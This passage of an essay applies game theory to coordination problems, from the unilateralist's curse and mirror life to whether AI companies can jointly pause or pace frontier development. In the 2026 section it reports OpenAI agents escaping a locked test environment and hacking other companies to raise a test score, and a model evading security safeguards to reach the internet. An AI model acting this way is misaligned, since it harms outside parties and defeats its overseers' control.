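Deference requires less reasoning. Each laboratory keeps its own opinion but lets the group, or one member of it, decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues think even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide, but they prefer that people defer to existing laws and customs where these prevent solo action, or hold a majority vote. People who can't communicate should each imagine a vote and act only if they think it would pass.

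Here is how several rules would perform for the ten laboratories:

| Rule | Chance of a release if it would be harmful | Chance of no release if it would be good |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory follows its own judgement | 65% | Almost zero |
| Each one in favour goes ahead 26 percent of the time | 23% | 7% |
| One named laboratory decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must be in favour | 0.01% | 0.2% |
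| All ten must be in favour | Almost zero | 65% |

A vote works so well because the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they had all relied on the same faulty study, voting would only repeat the study's mistake.

### Which rule, and who else follows it

Many rules would prevent the unilateralist's curse, so the laboratories have to settle on the same one. If one laboratory believes the oldest should decide and another believes the largest should, both may think the decision is theirs, which raises the chance of a harmful release from 10 to 19 percent. If each of the ten thinks somebody else is in charge, nobody will release the mosquito, even if it would end malaria.

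"Do not act unless the group would" is a good candidate for a focal rule. Every laboratory can follow it in the same way, by continuing to hold back for now, and nobody has to find out who is oldest or tallest. A team reasoner looking for a rule that would serve everyone could easily arrive at it.

But the rule does little to restrain a laboratory that knows nothing about the others' views. If it favours release and is 90 percent sure it is right, it should also expect most of the others to agree, so it will imagine a vote that passes. The rule restrains the laboratory only if it has some evidence that it is more optimistic than the others. A public statement by the other laboratories would provide that evidence, and so might the fact that others have had the mosquito for years without releasing it.

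Each laboratory also needs the others to follow the rule, because its own restraint achieves less if they don't. Unlike a hunter in a stag hunt, though, a laboratory that cares only about the result loses nothing by holding back alone, since the same mosquitoes escape whether or not it joins in. The chance of a harmful release is 10 percent if one of ten laboratories ignores a vote and follows its own judgement, and 27 percent if three do.

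Real scientists also want credit, and Bostrom and colleagues note that prizes go to whoever is first. A laboratory that waits while another publishes therefore misses out on credit. This makes the situation more like a stag hunt, where holding back makes sense only for a laboratory that is confident the others will hold back too.

Fear of what others will do can also break restraint. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and helped to start Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence. If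 an actor considers itself safer than its rival, then the worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to move first. The paper also calls this the unilateralist's curse, but its actors compete for a prize, whereas those in the original model of the curse share a goal and differ only in judgement.

### When acting alone is right

The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

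Some of these examples fit the curse poorly. Tubman helped people escape from slavery, and the slaveholders who opposed her did not share her goal. Petrov, a Soviet officer, concluded in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He acted on his own judgement, but in favour of restraint.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, is a harder case because most of the others with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. That reconciles the leak with the principle, but it also gives someone who wants to act alone some freedom to choose voters who agree with him.

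Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also concede that following their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), they called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church. Successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. Humanity may also have been lucky that its many separate acts of defiance, which together amounted to one large gamble on science, succeeded. Or the curse may have offset people's excessive deference to authority. If it was luck, people should now follow the principle, but if they are still too deferential, following it could make things worse.

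The objection is weakest for irreversible steps. Galileo's critics could check his claims and reject any that were wrong, but nobody could remove the rabbits from Australia once they had spread. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* accepts solo action where the harm would be small and easy to undo, or where the person acting bears the downsides and everybody benefits.

A second objection is that one agent can also block something the group should do. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and the last row of the table shows how bad it can be. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic member decides. In the rule "do not act unless the group would", "the group" therefore has to mean a majority or something like it. If the laboratories act only when nobody objects, they will miss a good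 release 65 percent of the time.

Holding back can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose the new gene could end malaria, so missing a good release would be much worse than making a harmful one. If it were more than 5.5 times as bad, the ten laboratories would do better to each follow their own judgement than to let one of them decide for all. A vote would still be better than either approach unless missing a good release were more than about 400 times as bad. Inaction is therefore a good default while a group decides, but it should not replace the decision. The case for a vote is weaker if people die of malaria while the laboratories arrange one.

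Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Market economies rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but Armstrong doubts that one would do so if the rest of the world objected.

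Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most when there is a small chance of extreme harm, when an area is poorly regulated, and when a technology is new. He puts future AI in all three categories. When critics questioned experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities, an approach better suited to ordinary risks than to a possible pandemic.

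One team made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published the work, though others might have refrained for fear of helping someone make smallpox. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a real case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred does what the other ninety-nine would leave alone.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have sometimes managed to pause research together. In July 1974, eleven scientists in the United States, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

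The letter's signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, so the people making the request would have to stop their own work. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

The scientists had several advantages. The technique was new, and few laboratories could use it. The letter named particular experiments, so researchers could easily tell whether theirs were included. It also showed anyone tempted to go ahead that leading colleagues disagreed, information that an imagined vote doesn't provide. And waiting about seven months for a conference is a much smaller sacrifice for a scientist than giving up a line of research for good.

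### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Many scientists fear that immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, would fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

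In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at another Asilomar meeting signed a similar appeal, according to Think Global Health. The appeal allowed for mirror life if research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe.

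Several American funders have since refused to pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But in February 2026, Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told him the lack of one was disappointing, because a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

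The scientists gave up little by stopping. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria seem to have no substantial benefits. But the body breaks down individual mirror molecules more slowly, so they may make longer-lasting drugs. Researchers therefore want a line that permits the molecules and forbids the organism.

A finished mirror cell would differ in kind from anything before it, so a ban on making one is a bright line. But the ban leaves no margin for error. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist Sebastian Oehm said that a limit shouldn't come just before the final disaster, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk.

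The best-known candidate for an earlier line is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could be a big step towards a mirror cell. At a September 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant called for unambiguous technical milestones as stopping points, and another suggested that the mirror ribosome might be one. Others want mirror ribosomes for making drugs. Fady would rather nobody made them, but could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell. That exception would make the line harder to check, because the same ribosome would be allowed in a test tube but not in a cell.

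The restraint on mirror life seems to have held so far, though nobody has yet been able to break it. BBC Science Focus reported no known attempts to make mirror organisms in July 2026, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described them as still hypothetical in November. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* cites estimates that creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. The 1974 pause is better evidence that a public call can restrain people, because some of the scientists who held back could already do the experiments. For mirror life, the best evidence is the decisions to abandon or scale back funded projects.

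The newer restraint, on mirror life, also has to last much longer. The UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people might attempt it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a step whose harm is twice the typical error in agents' estimates of its value has an 11 percent chance of going ahead when any one of five agents can take it, and a 90 percent chance when any one of a hundred can.

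Some scientists already doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues that mirror bacteria would probably pose less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. He points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is funding experiments that study such questions without making a mirror organism. The experiments could show that the ban is unnecessary or, if Perrin is wrong, persuade people who share his view before any of them can act on it.

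Limiting a vote to those who can act may also exclude people who hold back, a general problem that Bostrom and colleagues raise. If only the people able to build a mirror cell could vote on whether to build one, scientists who had abandoned the work as too dangerous would have no vote.

Governments could instead reduce the number of people who can act alone. One proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but nothing resembling a whole genome. A scientist who disagreed with everyone else would then have to find a supplier willing to break the law, or learn to make the DNA herself.

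## Whether AI developers face a coordination problem

The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria lost little, but an AI company that stops building stronger models may lose its place in a huge market. Whether such companies can hold back together depends on what each would gain by continuing to build stronger models while the others kept their word.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Finch, could each build a far more capable AI system. Joint restraint is stable for a company when

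R ≥ W − qL

Here R is the value to the company of both companies holding back, W is the value of winning the race while the other holds back, q is the chance of catastrophe that its racing would add, and L is the company's loss in a catastrophe. If R is 10, W is 30 and L is 100, racing alone is worth 30 − 100q, which equals R when q is 20 percent. If q is higher than that, a company that is sure the other will hold back does best to hold back too.

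Suppose that if both companies race, each has an even chance of winning the 30, and that a company that holds back while the other races wins nothing. One racer creates all the danger, so a second adds none.

| Added chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 28 | 13 | −2 | Both prefer an open race |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
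| 30% | 10 | 0 | −15 | −30 | Stag hunt |

Below 5 percent, the companies would rather race than hold back together, so they have no reason to coordinate on restraint. Between 5 and 20 percent, both would prefer joint restraint to an open race, but each would race even if the other held back. A focal point can solve the problem by itself only above 20 percent, and even then the companies have to trust each other. At 30 percent, by the earlier formula for p*, each must be at least 60 percent sure that the other will hold back.

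The loss of 100 is the company's own, which may be far smaller than the world's, because a bankrupt company can't pay for all the damage it has done. If the law could somehow make each company bear a loss of 1,000, joint restraint would be stable once q reached 2 percent.

### Companies that disagree about the danger

Suppose Alder puts q at 30 percent and Finch puts it at 10. Alder is then in a stag hunt, while Finch is in a prisoner's dilemma, so Alder would keep a pact that Finch would break. If Alder knows this, it will race too, like Anna in the gassy mine. To prevent the race, someone would have to persuade Finch that q is higher, because Finch would still break the pact even if Alder came to believe that q was 50 percent.

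Public estimates of the danger from AI don't show which game a company is in. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25 percent. That figure covers the danger from everyone's AI, whereas q is only the danger that one company would add by racing after the others had stopped. A company that trusts its own methods could think its q is low even if it thinks the total danger is high.

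Dearnaley also explains why a careful company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it sees an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If the rival is going to race anyway and each is equally likely to win, dropping out raises the chance of disaster from 30 to 40 percent. A rival with the same confidence in itself will draw the same conclusion. Two companies that care only about safety can therefore race each other, though at least one must be wrong about which is safer.

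### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, gave an early account of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make a company more likely to invest properly in safety even if it expects that a rival might not.

| Factor | What it means for Alder |
|---|---|
| High trust | It is more confident that Finch will hold back |
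| Shared upside | Holding back together is worth more |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth less |
| Shared downside | An open race is worth less |

They expected disagreement about risk to damage several of these factors at once. A less cautious company sees less harm in racing. A more cautious company therefore trusts it less and expects to suffer more by holding back alone. Close competition also makes matters worse, because a small burst of speed can change who is ahead.

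Askell and colleagues don't claim that a harmful race is inevitable. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they cite research suggesting that companies that enter a market later often do better. They also point out that drug companies gain from being early but don't usually race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive.

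They were more hopeful about repeated dealings, in which a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But they noted that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. A company that expects to pull permanently ahead has little reason to fear retaliation. This concern has become more pressing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

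### What the companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development, regardless of what its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic then dropped this commitment, arguing that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

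In June, Anthropic made a different kind of offer in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. If developers could verify that others had really slowed down, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did so too.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

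A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the statement asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that pacing would require. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. But the signers were asking for the means to slow down if necessary, a much smaller request than asking their employers to slow down.

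By September, some of the industry's leaders were saying that slowing down was becoming necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

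Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two need other companies and governments to act.

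Altman replied within days that companies should not wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that OpenAI was already writing "safety cases", explicit arguments that a training run is safe, before runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, responded favourably too, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

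On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

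Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, should surpass human abilities. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they called this a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make".

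### Pledges that wait for one another

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back provided that named others do so too. Few of the year's announcements were conditional on what rivals did:

| Statement or action | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's old promise to pause without adequate safeguards | No, but Anthropic dropped it |
| Anthropic's June offer to slow or pause | Yes |
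| The "Pacing the Frontier" statement | It promises no slowdown |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No |
| Anthropic's access for outside evaluators | No |
| Amodei's proposals for industry-wide and global limits | Yes |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | No |
| OpenAI's refusal to build superintelligence that people can't control | No, but it asks rivals to match it |

Anthropic's June offer comes closest to a conditional pledge, but the company stated only what it expects it would do and didn't name the other developers. OpenAI made a different conditional promise in 2018. It said it would stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

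Suppose Alder and Finch each make a binding pledge to pause if the other does. The pledges would help because neither company could race alone while the other paused. Even if q were only 10 percent, the companies would then be choosing between a joint pause worth 10 to each and an open race worth 5. But if both race, neither has broken its pledge, so both could keep racing indefinitely, each waiting for the other to stop.

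Two AI developers could coordinate a pause by naming a date. Each could promise to stop on 1 March if the other had made the same promise by the end of February. They would also have to agree on what counts as stopping. Anthropic's essay adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

A third company, Wren, makes this harder. If Finch will pause only if both Alder and Wren do, and Wren promises nothing, all three keep racing. Finch could drop Wren from its condition and pause with Alder, but Wren might then catch up. The phrase "at or near the frontier" hides this choice because it doesn't specify whether American companies should wait for Chinese ones before pausing.

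Conditional pledges are also weak evidence of a company's intentions, for the reason Aumann gave about promises. In the example, a company that races gains 15 more if its rival pauses. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accused Anthropic of insincerity in June, saying that before an expected public share sale, the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take.

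A delay is better evidence if it sets the company back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would use its computers for the next stage anyway. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. By the same model, keeping up the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

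Small steps like these can still build trust. If Anthropic waits two weeks and nobody follows, it has lost little, and if OpenAI adopts a similar wait, both companies have a reason to try a longer one. Each company needs to see the other's steps. In Brandts and Cooper's experiments, firms recovered more often when workers could see one another's effort. But if capabilities double several times while the companies lengthen their waits by a week at a time, they may reach the dangerous level before they trust each other enough to stop.

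### Dilemma, stag hunt or neither

Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company that slows alone could lose the race. This description fits a stag hunt equally well. The difference is that a company certain that all the others had stopped would also stop in a stag hunt, but would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic says in an essay that it expects it would stop too. But the essay also says "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead.

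Both statements can be true if much depends on whether the others would notice. Suppose there is a chance d that Finch discovers Alder's secret racing in time to resume its own. Cheating is then worth 30 − 15d − 100q to Alder, and joint restraint is stable when

q ≥ (20 − 15d) ÷ 100

| Chance that the other company notices in time | Added chance of catastrophe needed for stable restraint |
|---|---|
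| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

If violations are certain to be detected, the pact is stable for any company that prefers it to an open race. Good verification could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

A company can sometimes slow down alone without falling far behind, at least for a short period. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July break-in and still released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

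Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the obstacles are as great as people assume. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the race are Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Grace asks whether a mutual pause would fail if these four discussed it and decided they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting difficult things done. China's leader would have to be involved too, but she asks what stops them from approaching him.

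The experiments give Grace's argument some support, since pairs and other small groups coordinate much better than large ones. She wrote it in April, before most of the year's public statements. Altman, Musk and Amodei have since spoken in favour of pacing, but they haven't announced a joint pause. That counts against the idea that they only needed to discover a shared concern, but less against her main point that they haven't tried very hard. If the four disagree about q, negotiating skill won't be enough, because the most optimistic of them would be agreeing to something he thinks is against his interests.

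Coordinating with Chinese companies would be harder than adding a fifth company in California. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long they can hold back before losing the lead if Chinese companies don't do the same. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex arms control process and argues that the race can't slow down.

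Lifland agrees that the American lead is too short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China turned out to be determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan avoids the problem of pledges in which each side waits for the other to act, because the United States moves first. But the United States would have to notice in time if the talks failed.

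Some critics think the motives behind the calls for restraint are mainly commercial. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity and then raced ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei's worries are real but come second to business. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argues that all its proposals would benefit the company.

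A leading company can sincerely support a pause that benefits it. If a pause would preserve Alder's lead, joint restraint might be worth 20 to Alder and only 5 to Finch. Restraint would then be stable for Alder once q reached 10 percent, but for Finch only once q reached 25 percent. Alder's support for a pause would be sincere, but Finch would have good reason to distrust it. Like Harrow and Pell, the companies would also want different limits.

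In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. His position is in tension with Anthropic's June offer to pause temporarily if others did. Altman has likewise said that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

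Slowing down sacrifices fewer benefits than pausing, which makes restraint more valuable to each company. But it also leaves some of the danger in place, so a company that breaks the limit adds less danger than one that breaks a complete pause. It isn't obvious whether a slowdown or a pause would be more stable.

Amodei relies partly on a different mechanism he calls a "race to the top". When people take jobs at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If careful companies attract better staff and more customers, they lose less by holding back when others don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds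 that Amodei admits the method still works for a company that isn't in the lead.

Others don't want AI development to slow at all. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a suggestion that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but give everyone else access. But the person who made it favoured opening up self-improvement to as many people as possible, and was mainly criticising Anthropic for allowing itself to do what it said others shouldn't. Someone who thinks the greatest danger is one company gaining too much power will see a pact among the leading companies as part of the problem.

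These disagreements affect how to interpret past failures. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says no company could be confident the others would follow, which makes this a failed stag hunt. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If most companies agreed with him, they had no shared interest in restraint, and better coordination would have made no difference. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

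### What a pause needs and what the law allows

Companies could coordinate openly, by signing an agreement, or tacitly, with each adopting the same limit because it expects the others to. American antitrust law makes open coordination risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to restrict output without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

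Felstead compares several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work and others stop developing similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the plan raises few antitrust concerns because the companies haven't agreed to anything. If they sign a formal agreement, the risk is much higher. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

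The features that make a pause work would also help a plaintiff's lawyer prove that the companies had an agreement. These include firm commitments, notification when a company fails a test, ways to check compliance, and penalties for cheating.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead acknowledges that courts might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm outsiders. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and even one that won might spend years in court.

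Tacit coordination on a focal point avoids much of this risk, though a court might still infer an agreement from a series of public invitations and matching replies. Its weakness is verification, because without an agreement each company must judge its rivals' restraint from the outside. Anthropic notes in its essay that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that countries took decades to build ways to check compliance with complex arms treaties.

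Companies can narrow this gap by separately making themselves easier to check. If Alder and Finch each admit outside evaluators who publish what they find, each can see whether the other is holding back, without either promising the other anything. A company can hire an auditor by itself, which may be why Altman could say that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, perhaps because no company can set a speed limit for the whole industry alone.

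Karpf doubts that voluntary evaluators will stay independent. They would work beside people who earn far more, so many might eventually apply for jobs at the companies they were checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it.

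Askell and colleagues describe a similar contrast between two older schemes. The American nuclear industry runs its own inspection body, which people generally consider more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. One likely reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator, which can penalise plants.

New government guidance could reduce the antitrust risk. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. That would help companies share research but might not protect a pause, because a pause deliberately restricts output. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that welcomed the inquiry,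 says the main question is whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. In June he saw no sign that one was imminent. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs. Such a law could also settle a disagreement like the one between Alder and Finch, because Finch would have to stop even if it still thought the danger was only 10 percent. It would not bind a company in China, so lawmakers would also have to decide what American companies should do if Chinese ones kept going.

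## Possible common limits for AI developers

Amodei's proposed law would let a government block dangerous training runs, but someone would have to decide which runs are dangerous. Alder and Finch face the same question if they want to hold back without a law. They can converge on a limit only if it stands out to both of them. To rely on it, each must be able to see when the other breaks it, and both must measure it the same way. They are also more likely to keep a limit that burdens them about equally, that neither can evade through clever accounting, and that keeps them away from the danger.

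### A halt before smarter-than-human AI

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it.

This limit stands out because people already compare AI with human ability, and because it directly describes the danger. But people have many abilities, and a model can surpass them in some before others. If Finch's model finds new mathematics but can't run a shop profitably, Alder can say that it has passed the limit and Finch can deny it.

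The limit also applies very late, like a ban that covers only a finished mirror cell. A company can't fully test a model until it has trained it, so Alder could break the limit by accident and find out afterwards. OpenAI's proposed limit on how far superintelligence surpasses people would apply even later.

A halt to all training would be easier to recognise because "no training", like "no gas", needs no number. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, favours starting with a halt and keeping it until developers have agreed on rules. This would suit the leading company best, because every developer would keep its current position. It would also stop a student from teaching a small model to sort photographs, so even supporters of a halt would probably want to exempt small models, which would require a numerical threshold.

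### Training compute

Legislators have usually set thresholds for AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate over limits. These laws give developers extra safety duties above the threshold but don't forbid larger models. Companies looking for a cap could adopt the same numbers.

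A limit on computing operations could serve as a Schelling point because a power of ten is easy to remember and an operation means much the same thing in every company. But Europe and California have each set a well-known number, so one developer might choose Europe's and another California's. California's number is ten times Europe's, and its count includes the operations a developer uses to improve a model after its initial training.

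Outsiders also find compute hard to measure. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Outside estimates had usually been too high, so people outside Anthropic couldn't reliably tell whether its models exceeded California's threshold.

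In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and a company could then build it without exceeding a cap of 10²⁶. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above that level, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

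Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. Anthropic has argued since June that the legal duties should start at 10²⁵ operations. At the same rate of progress, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of better algorithms. It would also burden the company with the best algorithms least, which gives the others a reason to prefer a different limit.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments and for generating training data, neither of which counts towards the size of the final training run.

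### Failed danger tests

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the plan whose legal risks Felstead examined, has five steps:

1. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. A developer whose model fails a set of tests pauses some of its research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
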